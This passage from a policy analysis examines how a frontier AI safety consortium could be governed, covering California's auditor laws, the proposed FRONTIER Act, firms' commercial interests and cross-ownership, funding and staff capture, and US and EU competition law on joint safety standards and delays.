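California has adopted a much weaker version of the idea. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state credential for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly makes hiring one optional for developers. An auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state can suspend or end an auditor's designation for conflicts of interest or failure to follow standards.

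A developer gains little in court from having been audited. If someone sues over harm from a model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) finds the meaning of this phrase unclear, but suggests that a court could count an audit in the company's favour. A developer that expects a bad report may choose not to commission one.

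An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety (California Senate Rules Committee, 2026). The signed law has the existing Government Operations Agency designate auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, will require everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law to register from 2029 and to follow rules on independence and record-keeping.

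In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the sponsor of AB 1405, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". California's two new laws regulate who may call themselves an auditor, but neither makes an audit a condition of releasing a model, so the industry can still assess its own models.

That could still help a consortium if its rules required members to use state-designated auditors, because the secretariat would not have to judge auditors' qualifications itself and no member could pressure it to accept a friendly one. Mondaq reports that on 18 September Newsom brought the deadline for the designation criteria forward to May 2027 and asked for advice on placing these auditors inside frontier companies.

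### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to undergo independent verification. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026, after revising a draft from June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was still in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

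The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply this duty only to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models it uses internally.

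Several provisions would stop a developer from hiding a bad result. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it planned to address any fault, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

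The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as plants did in Gujarat. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had pointed out the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to write down every fault they find, and possibly some doubtful ones. Officials could also order a second assessment to check the first, much as the Gujarat researchers repeated some of their auditors' visits.

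The June draft gave the government a larger role in setting the standard. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's account in the Washington Examiner, described CAISI as setting the acceptable level of risk with other officials and outside experts. The July bill requires precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This formula leaves a great deal of discretion to the verifier that has to apply it.

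A developer could refuse to fix a fault without clearly breaking this part of the bill. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not filing a response, but it does not list refusing a recommended correction. Even the maximum fine every day for a year would total $365 million, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

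Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days after a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court, but would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the order.

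These powers would make government intervention more predictable. The bill would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer would know the grounds and the time limits. In June 2026, Anthropic had to negotiate without established grounds or time limits.

But the threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the seven-firm case, a model that breaks into a test network on two attempts out of ten might well fall below that threshold, and the launching firm could then go ahead. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix faults before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom is right to want this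 gap filled, and a consortium could fill part of it by making its members promise to carry out a verifier's corrections.

The office in charge is another weak point. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new Under Secretary's duties, which include writing the licensing rules for verifiers and the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The bill creates the post in a one-sentence definition. Most of those rules would be due within 180 days of the law taking effect, so a new official would have to write them while still hiring staff.

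A member-controlled consortium could hardly become a verifier, because applicants would have to prove their independence from the AI industry. But it could write test methods for verifiers to use. The Standards Authority might fit that role well, since a licensed verifier would supply the access and the reports to government that the Authority currently lacks.

### Does legal backing protect the incumbents?

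Legal backing can turn a safety rule into a barrier to competition. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, argues by analogy that if only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage stops new bridges as effectively as a ban. It also cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which is at least a reason to look at who would benefit.

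Some designs are more likely than others to disadvantage small developers. If every model had to pass a test before release, a small developer could be left waiting in a queue while a large one, with staff who know the process, got through. The FRONTIER Act does not require a verifier's approval before a launch, so a backlog would delay reports rather than products. Only the largest companies would need a licensed verifier. Smaller frontier developers would face lighter duties, although those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit.

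Thomas replies that the cost of taking part is small beside the cost of training a frontier model. That argument is convincing for a company about to spend billions, but less so for one that builds on another company's model or for a future developer that reaches today's frontier cheaply. Ball points out that a fixed threshold covers more firms, including smaller ones, as technology advances. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms from that effect, but the Act could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

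A shortage of verifiers would hurt enforcement more than it would hurt small developers. If only one organisation could assess the largest companies, the government could not revoke that organisation's licence without leaving them all unverified, and the organisation would know this. The bill asks Congress's auditors to report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The reports would not increase the number of verifiers, but they would show whether the threat to revoke a licence was credible.

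Incumbents could most reliably use such a system against newcomers by controlling its rules. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency, not the private body, decide which developers the rules cover, and he wants the criteria to include startups so that they can vote. The same reasoning applies to expulsion. Once developers need membership to do business, expelling a small one would force it to close, so its competitors should not be able to vote for expulsion.

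## How funding and commercial interests shape decisions

Almost every safety rule costs some developers more than others. A consortium's designers can often guess which firms will try to block a rule by looking at how each firm makes money.

| Interest | Firms that have it | Rule they would gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Extra tests that apply only to the most capable models |
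| Followers | Meta, xAI, Cohere | Tests that cost every firm the same, or a fixed wait before release |
| Open-weight developers | Mistral, and Meta for some models | A duty to be able to withdraw a model after release |
| Cloud hosts | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | A duty to cut off customers whose models fail a test |
| Chip sellers | Nvidia | A limit on computing power, or a general slowdown |
| Listed companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | Publication of test results at unpredictable times |

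An open-weight developer lets anyone download its model's weights and run them, so it can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous flaw. A closed developer keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model. A rule requiring every firm to be able to withdraw its models would therefore cost a closed developer little but could put an open-weight developer out of business.

Many firms have more than one kind of commercial interest. Google builds leading models, rents out computing power, owns part of Anthropic and answers to public shareholders. Its vote on a consortium's board might depend on which of its divisions briefed its representative.

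### Do the firms' stated positions fit their interests?

Mark Zuckerberg's opposition to a federal regulator mostly fits his company's commercial interests. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* relays a Politico report that he told President Trump in August that he opposed the idea. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a new model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. A fixed wait would also keep a company that is behind from catching up by testing less and releasing sooner.

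Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so it gains when more companies train more models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged governments to build more data centres and avoid rules about "theoretical harms", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on 'theoretical' harms*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* describes an interview in which he argued that developers who couldn't contain their experiments should have to close. That position fits Nvidia's interests less neatly, because those developers buy its chips. But he raised closure only as a hypothetical, and his practical advice was to apply existing laws.

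Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly gave Trump another reason to reject the regulator, arguing in private meetings that it would concentrate power in certain companies and obstruct competition (TRT Haber, *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*). All three had commercial reasons to say so, but they may still be right. Some people in the industry have a similar worry about how the planned Standards Authority would affect open-weight developers.

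Cohere criticised the leading developers' plan but then joined Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris declaration on AI safety. BetaKit reported that the signatories agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Cohere's objection therefore looks like a concern about concentrated power, since a firm with that concern should accept a strict rule if outsiders help write it, whereas a firm that mainly fears delay should oppose the rule whoever writes it. Mistral's signature is more surprising, because a company can't shut down other people's copies of a model after publishing its weights.

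Zuckerberg's essay suggests that he is concerned about delay, and a month's wait would be no shorter if Meta helped write the rule. Meta and Nvidia's signing of the White House Accord is weak evidence that they would accept a binding test. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The Paris declaration has no known means of enforcement either, so Cohere and Mistral also risked little by signing it.

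The leading developers' support for common standards is hard to interpret. Amodei and Hassabis may ask for tests because they fear what their models could do, because expensive tests would protect their lead, or both. Their votes would be better evidence of their motives than their essays, especially a vote for a test that their own model was likely to fail and a rival's was likely to pass.

### How commercial stakes cause delay

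Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2012) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Each side knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. The better proposal tends to win because its supporters hold out longer, but the delay hurts everyone.

A simplified example, which ignores differences in quality, shows how long the delay can be. Suppose two groups of firms want different versions of a test. Each group gains $30 million if its version wins rather than the other's, and each month without a standard costs each group $2.5 million. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if the other group has at least a one in twelve chance of giving up in that month, since a twelfth of $30 million is $2.5 million. If each group gives up at exactly that rate, the average delay is about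 six months. Waiting then costs each group about $15 million on average, which cancels out the value of an even chance of winning $30 million. Both groups would have done better, on average, by tossing a coin on the first day. If the stakes double to $60 million, the average delay doubles to a year.

An immediate coin toss can choose the worse proposal, and Farrell and Simcoe found that it may do better or worse than waiting for one group to give up. They also found that a neutral participant who can break deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. A group with a weak proposal tends to give up early, so if neither has given up after a long time, both proposals are probably good, and a neutral chair risks little by picking either one.

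If everyone knows the chair's deadline, though, both groups may wait for it. Suppose the chair will toss a coin after three months. Waiting until then costs each group $7.5 million and gives it an even chance of $30 million, so neither gives up and the chair always has to decide. The secretariat should therefore spend those months running both versions of the test on the same models, so that the chair can base the decision on the results.

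Safety standards differ from Farrell and Simcoe's model, in which both sides lose by waiting. In the seven-firm case, the launching firm gains from every week without the stricter test, so it has no reason to give up before its launch. A consortium could reverse this incentive by applying the stricter draft provisionally until the members agree, which would make the launching firm want a quick agreement. The provisional period should be short, because the firm would have good reason to complain if the draft was bad.

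Farrell and Simcoe also found that reducing each side's stake in the outcome can shorten delays and encourage firms to improve their proposals. For example, the consortium could exempt any model within a month of its release. The firm launching the model would probably stop objecting, but the new test would not cover the model that made it urgent.

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Simcoe found evidence that commercial conflict slows committees. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003 as the internet became a business. He compared documents meant to become standards with the organisation's other documents, because a general problem, such as too many participants, should have slowed both. He linked the slowdown in standards to conflicts over who would gain from them.

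The comparison can't rule out every other explanation, since the proposed standards may also have become technically harder. The delays could be worse for AI. Companies that make network equipment eventually have a reason to settle on a common standard because their products have to work together, whereas an AI developer can sell its model without any safety standard.

### When member firms own parts of each other

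Some of the developers that would vote on a safety standard own stakes in others. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 per cent when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI said that Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after the restructuring of OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI has raised more money since, so Microsoft's share is probably lower now.

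Suppose that firms with these links vote together in a body made up of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Amazon, Anthropic and Google would have three votes together, Microsoft and OpenAI would have two, and Meta would have one. For the last two columns of the table, also suppose that each independent voter, whether a firm or a group, accepts a proposal with probability 0.9.

| Votes required | Who can block alone if linked firms vote together | Chance of passing if all six vote independently | Chance of passing if linked firms vote together |
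|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Either group, or Meta | 53% | 73% |
| Five | Amazon, Anthropic and Google; or Microsoft and OpenAI | 89% | 81% |
| Four | Amazon, Anthropic and Google | 98% | 89% |

If a proposal needs five votes to pass, Meta's vote never matters, because the proposal needs both the largest group's three votes and the two that Microsoft and OpenAI share. If it needs four, Meta's single vote is worth as much as those two, because either is enough to pass a proposal that the largest group supports. Both effects depend on which members vote together as well as on the number of votes required.

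Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the shares alone give them no power to direct the company. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect and remove most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic and these investors don't always take the same public positions. Anthropic had signed the Paris declaration, for example, but Google had not. OpenAI is planning the Standards Authority with both companies.

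Contracts could give the investors more influence than their shares do, because a company might hesitate to outvote suppliers it depends on. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud companies resell its models for a fee. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned that they might give priority to their own computing needs.

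A firm that owns part of a competitor can still gain from that competitor's setbacks. Suppose a failed test delays an Anthropic model and reduces Anthropic's value by $1 billion. Google would lose $134 million on its Anthropic shares, but it would gain overall if customers switching to its Gemini models added more than that to the value of its own business. So Google might vote with Anthropic on a general standard and against it on a particular model.

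Outsiders would find it hard to check whether firms with financial ties vote together on the Frontier Model Forum's board. A new consortium could make this easier by publishing each member's votes, shareholdings in other members and large contracts with them.

It could also treat firms as linked above an ownership threshold. The usual 50 per cent threshold would cover none of these holdings, and even 15 per cent would miss Amazon and Google. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99 per cent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all. The rule should therefore count convertible notes and non-voting shares, and a 10 per cent threshold would be more useful.

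Independent directors should make decisions about particular models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so barring investors from votes on its models would leave Meta and OpenAI to decide alone whether their competitor's model had passed. Barring investors still seems fairer than making all linked firms share one vote, because Amazon and Google compete with each other and are linked here only through Anthropic.

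### Who pays the secretariat

A firm that can't block a decision can still threaten to withdraw its funding. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the White House was considering either a body like FINRA, funded by the firms it oversaw, or a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that developers would also fund the Standards Authority, which would lack the government supervision that FINRA has.

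The number of funders affects how dangerous this dependence is. More than 3,000 firms help fund FINRA, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. If the Standards Authority's three founders paid equal shares and one left, it would lose a third of its income.

Suppose the seven-firm consortium spends $70 million a year, much of it on computing power. If the firms split this equally, each pays $10 million a year, and the secretariat could survive losing any one of them. But $10 million is a lot for a small developer, which might decide not to join.

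A levy in proportion to revenue would be fairer to small firms, but it would make the consortium depend more on the large ones. If the launching firm has 40 per cent of the members' combined revenue, it pays $28 million a year and can threaten to withdraw 40 per cent of the budget. The consortium could cap any firm's share at 20 per cent, or $14 million, and spread the rest among the others. It could also build up a reserve. One year's spending would replace a $28 million contribution for two and a half years, or a $14 million contribution for five.

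Multi-year commitments, such as the three years that the Frontier Model Forum asks for, mean that firms cannot credibly threaten to withhold funding until renewal. If all seven commitments end together, the firms can bargain as a group and demand a more lenient director in return for renewing. The consortium should stagger the dates so that only two or three firms renew in any year. The contracts should also specify an amount, since a firm that has promised only "support" can keep its promise with a token payment.

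An endowment would almost entirely remove the threat of a firm withholding money. If the secretariat spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it needs $1.75 billion to cover $70 million, or $250 million from each firm. The total is huge for a new non-profit, but each firm's share is only about 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic has committed to spend with Google. The founders' stronger objection is that an endowed secretariat could do poor work for decades and still pay its staff. To limit that risk, they could endow only the director's office, the lawyers and the incident desk, and fund testing through a levy. A firm that stopped paying could then slow testing, but it couldn't stop the staff from issuing warnings or publishing a refusal.

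Contributions in kind deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Free computing power from Google or Amazon would save the secretariat a lot of money, but the donor could withdraw it during a test. The secretariat would be safer taking cash, or credits the donor can't cancel, and keeping a contract with a second host.

None of these arrangements stops a firm from withholding its model.

### Who appoints and dismisses the director

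Zuckerberg urged Trump in an August call that the people appointed to the regulator share the president's light-touch approach, but he didn't ask him to drop the regulator, according to one person briefed on the call and cited by Mint. If that account is right, his request could be more useful to a firm than a veto, because a sympathetic director would rarely propose a strict test that the firm would need to block.

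With a single long term, perhaps six years, the director would not have to worry about reappointment. Only the independent directors should be able to appoint or dismiss the director, and dismissal should require a reason listed in the bylaws, such as misconduct or repeated failure to meet deadlines. Members could request a dismissal in writing but not vote on it. If the post falls vacant, a deputy should have full powers. Otherwise, a firm with an upcoming launch could gain by delaying the search.

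How well these rules work depends on who appoints the independent directors. If the member firms do, they can control the secretariat indirectly. If a government does, it can appoint people who share its political aims, and the current American president has promised never to "stifle" AI. A mixture is probably safest. The firms, a scientific academy, a group of large customers and an insurers' association could each appoint some of the directors, with none appointing a majority. Insurers and large customers have interests too, but these are less likely to match those of a firm three weeks from launch.

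### How members can capture the staff

A secretariat can become too friendly to its members even when it is formally independent of them. The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for a developer or hope to work for one. If an evaluator left Anthropic with $5 million of its shares, and a failed test would lower the share price by 2 per cent, reporting the failure would cost the evaluator $100,000. New staff should have to sell such shares within a few months, and should not work on their former employer's models until they have done so.

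The prospect of a future job can influence an evaluator as much as a past job. The consortium could bar evaluators for a year from joining any firm whose models they had tested, but it would have to pay them enough to accept this restriction, and probably keep paying them during that year. A strict rule would also reduce the already small supply of experts. It makes sense to apply the longest restrictions to the few people who decide whether a model has passed, and lighter ones to the engineers who run the tests.

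Members can shape the secretariat's work through the budget without voting on a standard. If they approve spending line by line, they can leave a cyber test in the rulebook but remove the money for running it. To prevent this, the bylaws should have members approve a single total and let the director divide it. Staff may still leave a test out of their budget request because they expect members to dislike it. Publishing the staff's first request beside the final budget would show the cuts members made, but not the tests staff had already left out.

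The secretariat's staff also have their own interests. If the secretariat's income rises with the number of members, its head has a reason not to expel anyone. If it rises with the number of tests, the staff have a reason to run unnecessary ones. Every two or three years, outside evaluators chosen by neither the staff nor the member firms could repeat a random sample of the tests. If they failed many models that the secretariat had passed, the independent directors would have grounds to replace its head.

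## Competition law and conflicting national rules

A safety consortium's bylaws can let its members, staff or independent directors make a decision, but the law may forbid what they decide or require a member to do the opposite. Competition law is the first obstacle, because the members are rivals and some safety rules restrict what they sell.

### Why a joint delay is riskier than a joint test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", which means the firms can't defend the agreement by explaining why they made it. Limits on output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a promise among developers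 to stop building and releasing models looks very much like a limit on output.

A shared test method leaves each firm free to decide what it sells and when. If the seven firms agree that ten attempts measure a model's hacking ability better than a single attempt, their customers learn more about each model and the firms still compete to release the next one. An agreement that nobody will release a model before June would stop that competition. The fourteen-day delay after a failed test falls between these two cases because it affects only models that fail, but it is still an agreement among rivals to keep a product off the market.

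Felstead compares three versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test and the other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, because Section 1 requires an agreement. If the developers formally promise one another to stop, a court might find the promise illegal per se. In the middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops work on another firm's product.

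A neutral secretariat therefore reduces but does not remove the legal risk of a delay. The features that would make a pause work, such as binding promises, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Good motives may not protect a consortium either. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. An AI consortium could reply that an unsafe model harms people who never bought it, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason. Few company lawyers would want to test that argument in a case that could last for years.

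| Consortium decision | Legal risk in the US | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn members about an attack method | Low | Leave out prices, customers and launch plans |
| Adopt a common test method | Fairly low | Open drafting, written reasons and access for non-members |
| Publish a failed result | Moderate, if rivals influenced the result | Independent evaluators and a right of reply |
| Refuse a rival membership or a certificate | Moderate to high | Public criteria and an appeal to people outside the industry |
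| Delay a model that failed | High | A decision by independent directors, and advance review by the government |
| Cap everyone's computing power or set a common release date | Very high | A law that requires it |

### Two cases about standards bodies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low, and won an important customer from the dominant maker, McDonnell & Miller. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted an unfavourable reply. A staff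 member signed it and sent it on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), by six votes to three, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The Court reasoned that James and Hardin had acted with ASME's apparent authority, since outsiders reasonably took the reply to be the society's own view, and that ASME was best placed to prevent the abuse.

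The case shows the risk in staff decisions as much as in volunteers' decisions. Suppose a cloud host asks the seven-firm consortium whether a rival's model meets the standard. An engineer on loan from the launching firm drafts a damaging answer, and the secretariat sends it without checking. The consortium may then have to pay three times the rival's losses, and the other six firms will bear part of the cost. Having staff interpret the standard is safer only if they do the work themselves. Before the secretariat issues a ruling on a named product, a second person with no stake in the result should check the reasoning.

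*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. A manufacturer asked the association to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and an expert panel agreed. The makers of steel conduit, led by Allied Tube, then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. They spent more than $100,000 on membership and travel, and group leaders used walkie-talkies to direct the voting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

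The association's board refused to overturn the result because the steel makers had got round its rules but had not broken them. The Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that Allied Tube could not escape liability by calling its campaign an attempt to influence government. Firms are largely free to lobby legislators, but here companies with a financial interest in the decision had made it themselves, inside a private body.

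Following the bylaws is therefore no defence for a firm that rigs a vote. A consortium can make it harder to pack a vote with new members by denying a vote to anyone who joined after the proposal appeared. It should also watch for private agreements among existing members. If three closed developers agree to back a threshold because it will exclude an open-weight rival, they would have a problem like Allied Tube's without recruiting anyone.

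With a veto, a single steel maker could have blocked plastic conduit alone. Whether that would have been legal is less clear, because a firm can vote no without making a deal with anyone else. But the consortium would still have excluded the product, and a plaintiff would ask why. ISO's rule that a no vote needs a technical reason would give an honest firm a defence.

### What the law protects

Congress responded to such lawsuits with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge a standards organisation's work under the rule of reason, and an organisation that notifies the government in time pays actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must use procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act does not protect market-sharing, price-fixing or unnecessary exchanges of information about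 costs, sales and prices.

This protection covers the organisation but not the firms taking part, so Allied Tube could not have used it. A body in which only developers vote would also find it hard to claim the balance of interests that the protection requires. Outside voters would therefore give the consortium legal protection as well as legitimacy.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a standard normally falls outside the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the result on fair terms. A safety consortium that publishes a recommended test can meet the condition that compliance is voluntary, but one that obliges members to pass the test cannot. The obligation isn't automatically illegal, but the members can't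 rely on these conditions and have to justify its effects.

The Commission is more lenient towards sustainability standards. Participants can accept binding requirements if the scheme meets several conditions. One is that either their combined market share is no more than 20 per cent or the scheme does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The Commission's list of sustainability goals includes human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a consortium could argue that some AI safety rules qualify. That argument is untested, and the leading developers together would probably exceed 20 per cent of any relevant market.

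### The waiver dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and needed government support. He asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

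Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety rules but said that the companies could start work without an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's existing safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

The two companies could both be right, because they may have had different kinds of conversation in mind. Rivals can probably discuss attack methods and test designs under existing law. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models, which would not affect anyone's launch date. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, but that doesn't settle whether it would need one for a limit on how fast rivals all improve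 their models.

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He called this his personal view. He thought the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. His concern is reasonable, but it applies less to a waiver that covers only the sharing of test methods.

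The Justice Department, which shares responsibility for competition law, was more open to change. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said that the department might update a 2014 policy statement on cyber security to cover AI. He also said that no frontier developer had asked his office for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that, by 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a waiver for some conversations.

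The 2014 statement reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model for warnings about weaknesses in AI models, but not for decisions about release timing or the pace of development. American companies have also lacked general guidance since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, one submission proposed protecting joint research by firms with less than 25 per cent of a market. Such a threshold would help small developers more than it would help a consortium of the largest ones.

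On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*. They claim that the firms agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The complaint presents Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance, and it cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

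The complaint may well fail, since agreeing in public that an industry should slow down is not the same as agreeing to slow it down. No court had ruled on the claims when Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) described the case that month. The order the plaintiffs want would ban joint limits on the pace of development, computing power and release dates, but leave each company free to take its own safety measures. Under that order, the consortium could still recommend ten attempts, but it could not enforce the fourteen-day delay.

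A hypothetical example shows why lawyers worry about joint delays. If ten million people each pay $20 a month for a service, and a delay makes it 5 per cent less valuable for one month, they lose $10 million, which becomes $30 million in damages once a court triples it. The same effect every month for a year would bring the tripled damages to $360 million, and an American court can make any one of the firms pay the whole sum.

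Government guidance would give firms only limited protection. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Courts may find such a letter persuasive, but it doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. Most of the competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One noted that industries had often written anticompetitive standards and justified them as safety measures. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

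EU officials have sent mixed signals. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. But the EU's competition chief argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

A law would be the most secure basis for a delay, because a firm that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its rivals. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Until something like it passes, a consortium could have its staff run and publish the tests while each firm decides alone what to do after a failure. If the founders still want a binding delay, they should first ask for a review letter and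 leave the decision to independent directors. They should also keep launch dates out of members' meetings, though the consortium's director can collect them privately from each firm.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Governments also require firms to take steps that a consortium might prefer to postpone. California, New York and the EU have all set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. On 10 November 2026, after reviewing the Medicare incident, Australia announced a plan that would require frontier developers to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement does not define an incident or set a deadline.

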